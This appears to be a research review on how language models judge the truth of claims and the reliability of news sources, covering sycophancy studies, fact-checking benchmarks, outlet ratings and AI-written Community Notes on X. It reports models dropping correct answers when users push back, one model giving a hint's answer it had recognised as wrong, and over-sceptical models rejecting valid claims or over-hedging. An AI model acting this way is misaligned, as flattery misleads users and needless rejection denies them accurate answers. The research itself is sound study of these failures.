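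Blank and colleagues found that larger models were often more sycophantic. Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. The conflict with De Marez and colleagues' results may be due to the different kinds of pressure the two teams applied. De Marez and colleagues put the false suggestion in the original question, while Blank and colleagues had the user reject an answer the model had already given. Huang and Zhang found that a model's response to one kind of pressure is a poor predictor of its response to the other.

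*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) also reports more sycophancy in stronger models, which followed wrong hints on hard arithmetic problems. That result is based on only eight failures, in which the model typically worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hint's answer anyway.

*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) found the opposite trend in six models that rated how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits matched their descriptions. A high rating counted as sycophantic if the model's reasons mentioned few of the details in the description. The sycophancy rate fell from 22.3% for the smallest model to 6.0% for one of the larger ones, and its correlation with size (on a logarithmic scale) was −0.96. But none of the six models had more than 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that researchers usually count to measure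 a model's size. The prompts also contained no user opinion, so the study measured unsupported high ratings rather than agreement with a user.

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, the same researchers tested 13 language models with up to 20 billion parameters. They found no clear relation between a model's size and how much more sycophantic it became when playing a more agreeable character. Without a character to play, the smallest model agreed with every opinion it received, the largest agreed with 39%, and a 7-billion-parameter model agreed least often, at 12%. Many of the opinions concerned ethics or politics, where agreement isn't necessarily a mistake.

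Newer models are not always less sycophantic either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. In Anthropic's own audit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 and Opus 5 scored 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). The two sets of scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared.

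### Too much scepticism

A model can also err by rejecting too many claims. Chang gave models short cases and asked whether a claim about cause and effect was justified. The first part of the test had 50 valid and 50 invalid claims.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
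| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims. Chang suspects that safety training teaches models to refuse or reject claims when they should examine them, but acknowledges that he can't establish this from the results without access to the models' training. A news site that used such a sceptical model to screen reports would reject many accurate ones.

A sceptical model can still abandon correct answers when its user questions them. In the second part of the test, the user told models that their answers might be wrong and asked them to think again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 98.0% to 61.5%. The newer GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. GPT-3.5, the oldest and initially the least accurate, improved from 61.8% to 87.2% because it corrected all its mistakes and gave up only a fifth of its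 correct answers.

Chang also reports that GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-4 Turbo on questions about what would have happened in different circumstances. GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for GPT-4 Turbo, and answered "conditional" 92% of the time. But another breakdown in the paper lists GPT-5.2's excessive hedging at only 15%. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, so this part of the test is weak evidence that newer models have become too cautious.

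### Do better models become better judges?

More capable models should be better at judging claims that depend on knowledge or calculation, because they are more likely to answer correctly and stick to that answer. They also tend to be better at detecting lies told by other AI systems. But capability doesn't determine how readily a model calls a statement true or how much weight it gives the user's opinion. Training affects both, and training a model to reject false suggestions can also make it reject valid corrections. Anyone who upgrades the model behind a credibility tool therefore needs to remeasure its truth accuracy and lie accuracy, including with users who state opposite opinions about the same statements.

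## Tests of models on claims and news sources

A model judging a claim can look for evidence beyond the speaker's words, which are usually all it has when judging a speaker's honesty. Its accuracy on claims therefore depends heavily on the evidence it has. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched professional fact-checkers' verdicts on political claims 27% of the time from memory and 86% of the time when it received summaries of the fact-checkers' articles.

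### How an AI fact-checker works

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues describe earlier programs that split fact-checking into parts, such as finding claims, finding evidence and choosing a verdict. A chatbot with web search does everything in one response, but it still has to isolate the claim, search for evidence, select the evidence to rely on, compare it with the claim, and give a verdict.

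One false story shows how each step can go wrong. It appears in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment that the American public broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard. According to the story, thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Its source was a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported this. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video.

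A user might ask, "Why did thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stay in France illegally?" A chatbot that responds by explaining the soldiers' motives has accepted the unstated claim that they stayed. The story also includes the claim that *Le Point* reported it, which needs to be checked separately. Chatbots can often spot a false premise. When the researchers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the mistake.

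The chatbot then writes search queries and gets a list of pages. If many sites repeat a story and nobody has debunked it, most of the results will support it. In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A correction may exist only in another language. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. An AI tool found the debunking and summarised it for him.

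Meta AI's error about the soldiers was in selecting its evidence. It told the user that the claim came from a report by *Le Point*, when it should have checked whether the magazine had published one. A program that counts agreeing sources may also count ten websites repeating a fake video as independent confirmation, though they add no evidence beyond the video itself. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, warns that state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots in a NewsGuard audit sometimes confused established publications with Russian lookalikes.

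An answer can draw on good sources and still make claims they don't support. For example, a report that French hospitals had treated Ukrainian soldiers would not show whether the soldiers stayed illegally. A Washington University in St. Louis study, cited by NPR, examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The study found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction contained fabrications.

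Finally, the verdict has to be clear. Meta AI first presented the story as a magazine's reporting. It said that it couldn't find official confirmation from France or Ukraine only in its sixth paragraph, by which point many readers would have stopped.

Small failure rates add up over a sequence like this. If each of the five steps independently succeeded 95% of the time, all five would succeed only 77% of the time. But a chatbot can sometimes recover from an early mistake. Caulfield recommends asking it to look at the evidence and sources again, which he says usually produces a better answer. This should risk less sycophancy than telling the chatbot it is wrong, because the request doesn't favour a particular answer.

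### Political claims

DeVerna and colleagues compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on the same 6,137 claims, which PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. PolitiFact's six labels are "True", "Mostly true", "Half true", "Mostly false", "False" and "Pants on Fire", which is for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. Models could also answer "Not enough information".

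The main measure was macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that received it. The two combine as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the six labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A program that labeled every claim "False" would be right about 31% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.08, because it would score 0.48 on "False" and zero on the other five labels.

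The table shows macro F1 for eight of the models. For the scores in the last column, each model received six summaries of PolitiFact articles and had no web search.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
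| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

The models did badly when they answered from memory. GPT-4o was 27% accurate, below the 31% it would have scored by always answering "False", though some of its misses may have been abstentions. Judging by its scores, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, labelled roughly 70% of the claims "Mostly false", and it recognised almost none of the 639 true ones.

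Reasoning helped only a little. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o, but Google's reasoning model scored slightly lower than its non-reasoning counterpart. If a model lacks a fact, such as how much a government shutdown cost, it usually can't work it out by reasoning for longer.

Web search greatly raised the scores of OpenAI's models and slightly lowered those of Google's. GPT-4o with search linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash with search gave a link of any kind in only 14 of 6,137 answers, so it may not have searched, or may have made little use of what it found. So a chatbot with web access won't necessarily find and use the right page. Both companies have since released much stronger models, which may search better.

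### Looking up the verdict

Models scored highest when they could draw on GPT-3.5 summaries of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. For each claim, a search program added the most similar summaries to the prompt, which raised macro F1 by 233% on average.

However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. Prompts with six summaries included the one about the claim being tested 98% of the time. A model only had to recognise that summary and copy its verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are held back by lack of access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment shows that the models lacked the information, but not that they reason well about evidence, since copying a verdict requires very little reasoning.

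Researchers could test reasoning by deleting the verdicts from the summaries and measuring how far the scores fell. They could also remove the article about the claim and leave only articles on related subjects, which is closer to what a journalist faces when checking something new. The existing data include somewhat similar cases, in which the matching summary was missing. The models should usually have answered "Not enough information" in these cases, but they often gave a verdict anyway.

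Matching claims to an archive is still useful. Politicians and social media users repeat claims long after someone has debunked them, and a program that recognises an old falsehood can save a fact-checker from starting again. The mistakes may also be mild. GPT-4o with both web search and the summaries had the highest macro F1 in the study, 0.92. It missed 36% of the "Pants on Fire" claims, but it probably labelled many of them "False", since it greatly overused that label.

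### Tests of consumer chatbots

In 2026, several organisations tested chatbots the way most people use them, through a website or an app, with search available and no archive of fact-checks in the prompt.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple and factual, and others concerned disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

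Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive questions, no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the question. But chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current or missed a change in policy. Several also described rules that applied in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The rules were real, but someone who relied on such an answer about benefits or voting could lose out.

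Repeating the questions daily revealed some inconsistency, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. A test that asks each question once would miss this. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on nine days out of ten, a person who asks on the tenth day gets a wrong answer and has no way to tell that it is wrong.

In August, Full Fact (2026) also published an analysis of how chatbots handled fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity had published fact-checks of the claims. In the later cases, the chatbots either didn't find the fact-checks or didn't use them properly. DeVerna and colleagues avoided most of this problem by putting the right article from their archive in the prompt.

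Chatbots did better in the experiment by NPR and NewsGuard. The researchers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the narrative was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions.

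NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began by directly answering the question or challenging its premise, accurately analysed the premise or the sources somewhere in the text, and reached the correct conclusion. It classed answers that did none of these as complete failures and those that did only some as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

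The AI summaries on search pages also debunked most of the narratives, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's AI Overview usually succeeded, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed more than half the time, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on a small sample.

NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search results. A page of results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this lenient standard, search results still failed more often than chatbots, but less often than AI summaries. The comparison probably understates the chatbots' advantage, because a user might click on a bad link on a page that passed.

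All 15 narratives in the test were false, so it measured how often chatbots reject falsehoods but not how often they accept truths. A chatbot that called every narrative false would have earned a perfect score. A fair test would include some true reports, since real reports about wars can sound as unlikely as propaganda. With only 30 questions per chatbot, each chatbot's individual score has a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points.

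Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers similar criticism of its other audits by arguing that real users often have assumptions they want a chatbot to confirm, and that some deliberately try to produce propaganda. Both points are reasonable. Such tests show how chatbots handle attempts to mislead them or their users, but not how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

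### Why the results differ

A fine-grained scale makes the task much harder. A model that rates a "False" claim "Mostly false" gets no credit on PolitiFact's six-point scale, but would be correct in a true-or-false test. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 was right almost 70% of the time when the choice was true or false. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "True" claims to 47% for "Mostly true" ones. The 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "false" would be right 60% of the time in DeVerna and colleagues' own sample if "Half true" counted as true. Careful journalists could disagree about whether a claim is half true or mostly true, so some of the ratings counted as errors on the full scale may be reasonable.

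The age of a claim matters because articles, statistics and corrections usually exist for a settled claim, while in the first hours of a news event there may be little to find except rumours. Most of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' test were well over a year old when they published it, and they warn that models may do worse on breaking news. Axios reports that NewsGuard's 2025 audit found chatbots had become more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news events.

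According to the same audit, chatbots had begun to search the web and no longer declined to answer any of NewsGuard's prompts. Search improved some chatbots' answers, but a chatbot that always answers will sometimes repeat false claims it finds, when saying it didn't know would have misled no one. Researchers who count wrong answers also need to report refusals, because otherwise a cautious model that seldom answers could look better than a useful one.

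Different questions also make it hard to measure progress. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes a 2024 NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated false Russian narratives in a third of their responses. In the 2026 experiment, chatbots failed to debunk about a quarter. The difference doesn't establish an improvement, because the two tests used different narratives, chatbots, questions and definitions of failure. Companies can also fix particular answers once they hear about them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them.

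### Rating news outlets

A model can judge whether a source is usually reliable instead of checking each of its claims. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Edoardo Loru and colleagues gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites. They asked the models to classify each site as reliable or unreliable, without defining reliability, and compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings.

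The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites but were less accurate on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. This is the equivalent of a lie bias in rating sources. The errors may arise partly because NewsGuard considers factors such as corrections policy and ownership, which a site's homepage may not reveal.

Nearly half of the sites in the test were unreliable. Suppose instead that a user's reading list contains 1,000 outlets, 100 of them unreliable. Even if GPT-4o mini caught 97 of these, it would also flag 288 of the 900 reliable ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

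The models had more trouble with outlets of middling quality than with clear cases. Loru and colleagues also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, for 916 of the sites. The models often agreed with more than 90% of its high and low credibility ratings. For sites rated medium, GPT-4o mini answered "unreliable" 75% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers were more evenly divided. The models had to choose between two labels, so neither answer was clearly wrong for these sites.

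A model could also decline to rate an outlet it knows little about. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news sources. The models rated most of them, but the larger ones more often refused because they had too little information. A refusal may be the most accurate response for an obscure website, but a test that requires a rating every time will count it as a failure.

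### Political slant

Loru and colleagues found that, among sites NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than left-leaning or centrist ones. To make the comparison fair, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 sites from each combination of political leaning and reliability rating.

NewsGuard had rated these right-leaning sites as reliable, so the bias that conservatives sometimes accuse it of wouldn't easily explain this result. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models learned a correlation from their training text. If extreme right-wing language often appears alongside misinformation there, a model may underrate sound journalism that uses some of the same words. When the models listed keywords to explain their ratings, politicians' names such as "trump" and "biden" appeared prominently for the unreliable sites. These keywords are only indirect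 evidence of how the models reached their ratings.

The sources that models cite show a different slant. DeVerna and colleagues gave each website a political score based on whether Democratic or Republican Twitter users shared it. The OpenAI models with web search mostly cited highly rated sites that leaned towards Democratic users, even after the researchers left out PolitiFact. The models or their search tools may favour such sites, or the most reliable pages about these claims may come from sites that Democrats share more. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, and warn that either could make people distrust the verdicts.

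A model's answers can also depend on the user's language. NPR describes a recent study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese instead of English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom and think state control of the media has shaped what the models learned. NPR's own test used only English, so its results may not apply to people who ask about the same propaganda in Russian or Chinese.

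### Does the method matter?

Loru and colleagues argue that even when models agree with experts, the models are applying associations between words and ratings learned in training, while experts apply standards to evidence. They call the result "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

Their main evidence is that models could rate sites almost as well without seeing them. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78 when it received only a site's web address and 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 from the address and 0.79 from the homepage. The models evidently relied on what they already associated with the names. This doesn't prove that they ignored the content, though. Someone who knows the news business well could also rate most outlets by name, and would learn little more from one look at their homepages.

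The researchers also had fifty volunteers in Rome and a set of AI agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each volunteer and agent chose and ranked five out of six criteria, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, and then judged whether the outlet was reliable. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked transparency about ownership highly, which the volunteers seldom did, while the volunteers paid more attention to emotional language and professional writing.

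On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups judged, the agents identified all of the unreliable ones but wrongly rejected many reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's ratings. This is a small experiment with one model, but it raises a problem for the argument. If the volunteers were using genuine judgment, as Loru and colleagues suggest, it didn't help them tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones. The agents' attention to who owns a site is also closer to what professional fact-checkers do.

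Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue more generally in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a language model writes true and false sentences the same way, by predicting likely words, and that nothing in this process marks a sentence as true. Larger models only get better at estimating which words are likely. Connecting a model to a search engine makes its answers look more reliable but does not enable it to evaluate them.

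They also worry about the effect on users. People using a traditional search engine have to compare documents and decide what to believe, but a chatbot gives them a finished answer, so they can feel informed without having evaluated anything. On this view, better accuracy doesn't remove the problem and might make it worse, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

Some philosophers would reply that a judge can be worth believing whatever its method. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known version of this position, Alvin Goldman's reliabilism. In this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People are justified in believing a good thermometer's reading even though the thermometer doesn't understand heat. By the same reasoning, a user may be justified in relying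 on a model's ratings of news outlets if they are usually correct, even if the model only associates names with reputations.

The contrast with human judgment may also be overstated. According to an article in Scientific American, a person evaluating a news story considers, among other things, whether the outlet has a history of careful reporting and whether the events fit with how such situations usually unfold. Both judgments depend on associations learned from experience. A model chooses words by probability, but that doesn't explain how it calculates the probabilities. To make "Canberra" the most likely word after "the capital of Australia is", it must have stored information that matches the world.

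*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* defends a stricter standard than Goldman's. It argues that real knowledge is reflective, meaning that a person must be able to give reasons for a belief, not just get it from a reliable process. Chatbots can sometimes supply such reasons. When the researchers in NPR's experiment asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A user can check that reason regardless of how ChatGPT produced it, which wouldn't be possible if ChatGPT had only called the numbers unreliable.

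The method also matters to a reliabilist because it affects where a process will stay reliable. A model that judges by reputation may do well on famous outlets but fail on a new site, a respected newspaper that a new owner has turned into a propaganda outlet, or a convincing copy of *Le Point*. An average score over 2,286 established sites would not reflect those failures. Philosophers call a related difficulty the generality problem. The same judgment belongs to many processes, such as "rating news sites" and "rating news sites less than a month old", which can have very different success rates.

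Researchers could test how much a model relies on a source's name by showing it a reputable outlet's articles under an unreliable site's address, and vice versa. If the ratings followed the address rather than the articles, the model would be relying on reputation instead of content. Repeating the test with invented addresses would show how well the model judges sources it has never encountered.

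## AI fact-checking in use on X

Researchers usually choose the questions when they test chatbots, but on X, users ask their own. Both the questions and the answers are public, so researchers can study how people use AI fact-checkers in practice.

AI checks claims on X in two ways. A user can reply to a post and tag Grok or Perplexity, and the assistant posts its answer below the question without anyone reviewing it first. AI programs also write Community Notes, the short, sourced corrections that appear under misleading posts. Only after human volunteers approve a note is it shown to everyone who sees the post.

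### How X decides which notes to display

Since January 2021, volunteers have written Community Notes and rated one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X began admitting AI writers in September 2025. It labels their notes as AI-generated, and people still rate them.

If X simply counted votes, the political side with more raters could decide which notes appeared. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people rate helpful even though they usually disagree with each other. In simplified form, the algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

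rating = overall average + rater's leniency + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant) + note's helpfulness

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm estimates everything on the right-hand side from the pattern of ratings. It has no data on raters' politics, but the viewpoints it infers closely follow the left-right divide, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

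In a simplified example, the overall average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and raters' viewpoints are scored −1 on the left and +1 on the right. One note gets an average rating of 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right. A slant of −0.4 fully explains those ratings, so the note's helpfulness is 0. A second note averages 0.7 on both sides, which gives it no slant and a helpfulness of 0.2. If four-fifths of the raters are on the left, a simple average would rank the first note higher, by 0.74 to 0.70, but the bridging algorithm would still rank the second higher.

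X displays a note when its helpfulness score passes a threshold, which in practice takes at least ten ratings. Most notes never get a final decision.

This rule makes it hard for one side to push through a partisan note, but it doesn't establish that a note is true. Both sides may share a misconception, and an accurate note that one side dislikes may never appear. A 2024 study, cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Volunteers wrote those notes before X admitted AI writers, and the subject had plenty of authoritative sources.

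Contributors can also write a note explaining that a post is accurate, but X never displays these notes, even when raters find them helpful. Wack and Warren found the restriction in X's published scoring code.

### Who asks, and who sees the answer

The figures differ across several versions of the paper by Renault and colleagues. The total of more than 1.5 million requests comes from the latest version, from September 2026. An earlier version reported 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants. Most of the requests were about politics, economics and current events.

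People who ask Grok for fact-checks are more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. According to the earlier version, supporters of both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans, and both assistants are more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Studies using professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters had found the same difference in ratings, so it isn't unique to the two assistants.

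*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X, just over half of them in languages other than English. Users wanted to verify something in 17.8% of the exchanges and asked for general information in another 36.6%. The verification share is more than twice the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues reported, but the two teams covered different periods and languages and defined fact-checking requests differently.

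The median Grok reply in the sample had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts, so a typical answer is closer to private advice than to a public correction. About 77% of the users asked Grok only once, though some probably asked again outside the sample. Displayed Community Notes reach far more people than Grok's replies, and in one study that Miller and colleagues cite, reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared.

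### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

To check the answers, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts as true, false or uncertain. Wack and Warren report that in the latest version, Grok 3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time on 188 posts. The fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time.

In the earlier version, which used 100 posts, Grok matched the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. In the larger sample of 188 posts, the gap between Grok and the fact-checkers is only 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error is about seven points, so Grok could be somewhat better or worse than this suggests.

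Grok matches the fact-checkers about as often as they match each other, but it could still be less accurate than they are. When the fact-checkers disagree, as they do on four verdicts in ten, at least one of them is wrong or the post has no clear answer. Grok could also agree with them on the easy posts and make different mistakes on the hard ones. A higher match rate was possible, too. If all three fact-checkers rated every post, their level of agreement implies that always giving the majority verdict could match an individual fact-checker up to about 80% of the time.

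Grok and Perplexity also disagreed with each other. In the earlier version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false, so at least one of them gave a wrong or oversimplified answer on each of those posts. Versions of Grok that developers can use directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the Grok account on X did, so testing a model may not predict how well a product built on it will work. Newer versions of Grok have since replaced Grok 3.

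Answers like these can change what people believe. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, described only in the earlier version, AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the researchers revealed which assistant had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. The researchers gave participants the fact-checks, whereas people on X mostly see answers they have asked for, sometimes in the middle of an argument.

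### Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

Wack and Warren compared how Grok and Community Notes handled the same posts. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies nearly half a million over the two months. After they removed posts that had been deleted or were themselves replies, 29,294 posts remained.

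Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of those posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Wack and Warren conclude that users doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Their conclusion assumes that Grok is usually right, but the near-even split isn't evidence of that, because random verdicts would produce it too. As a check, they had a Perplexity model judge the posts from 600 queries. When it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is better evidence, but two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

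Grok's answers often gave users little they could check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

Community Notes contributors wrote at least one note on 15.6% of these posts, and X displayed a note on 3.3%. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Its median delay was 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post. Only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had one before anyone asked Grok about them.

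The two systems sometimes contradict each other. In 152 cases, Grok judged a post true while a displayed note marked it as misleading. Of the 171 notes on these posts, 57% said the central claim was false, while most of the others objected to missing context, misleading framing or a detail. In those other cases, Grok and the note can both be right.

Contributors also wrote 2,981 notes defending posts as accurate, none of which X could display. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that called posts misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), and Wack and Warren suggest that platforms test displaying them. One reason for caution is that notes defending posts Grok had judged false were rated helpful slightly more often (62.2%) than notes defending posts it had judged true (58.6%). Either Grok was often wrong about those posts, or a helpful rating is a poor guide to whether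 a note is correct. However, these figures are simple shares of ratings, and the bridging algorithm might have screened out many of the bad notes.

### A field trial of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker built their own AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that enough users had flagged, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It rejected 29.0% of the posts as unlikely to mislead and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.

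The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on average than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

Yet X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, while an AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer and collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22.

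The bridging algorithm penalises notes with few ratings by pulling their estimated helpfulness towards zero, so that a handful of enthusiastic raters can't get a note displayed. In a simplified version of the calculation:

estimated helpfulness = average helpfulness in the ratings × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + penalty)

Suppose the penalty is 10, the threshold for display is 0.30, and two notes each have an average helpfulness of 0.40. The note with 51 ratings gets an estimate of 0.33, so X displays it, while the note with 22 ratings gets 0.28 and stays hidden.

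To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. Among these raters, the AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. Slightly more of the AI notes would have qualified for display, but that difference could be due to chance. The method can't remove every effect of timing, because nobody knows which note a person read first, and someone who has already learned the facts from one note may find the next one less useful.

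Raters preferred AI notes by a modest margin. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, raters preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time, after adjustment for people who rated several pairs. Raters knew which notes came from an AI, so their opinions of AI may have affected the comparison.

Raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes, and less often called the AI notes argumentative or speculative, which may explain why they preferred them. But when raters found fault with a note, they called it incorrect about equally often whether an AI (24.0%) or a person (22.6%) had written it. The higher ratings are therefore evidence of better sourcing and a more neutral tone, but not of fewer factual errors.

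The AI's typical mistake was correcting posts that didn't need it. Critical raters called its notes unnecessary 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Its advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and it had little or none on AI-generated images and videos.

### AI notes across the platform

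R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026, which seems to contradict the field trial. This comparison covers every AI writer and every post, so people and programs were often writing about different posts. The human notes in Li and Bakker's study were on posts that many users had already flagged, which were probably better candidates for a displayed note.

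The human rate also counts notes that could never appear. AI writers can only call posts misleading, but 17.6% of the human notes called a post accurate, which made them ineligible to appear. Excluding those notes would raise the human rate to about 10.8% and narrow the gap, but most of it would remain.

The publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all Community Notes displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. The largest, X's own, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for the company. The number of notes displayed each day, whether written by people or AI, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

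X's program first predicts which posts are likely to get a note that raters will find helpful. Two versions of Grok research those posts and draft notes, and further programs reject drafts that seem unhelpful, repeat past mistakes or lack good evidence. After a note is published, another program tracks its ratings and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if the note seems unlikely to succeed.

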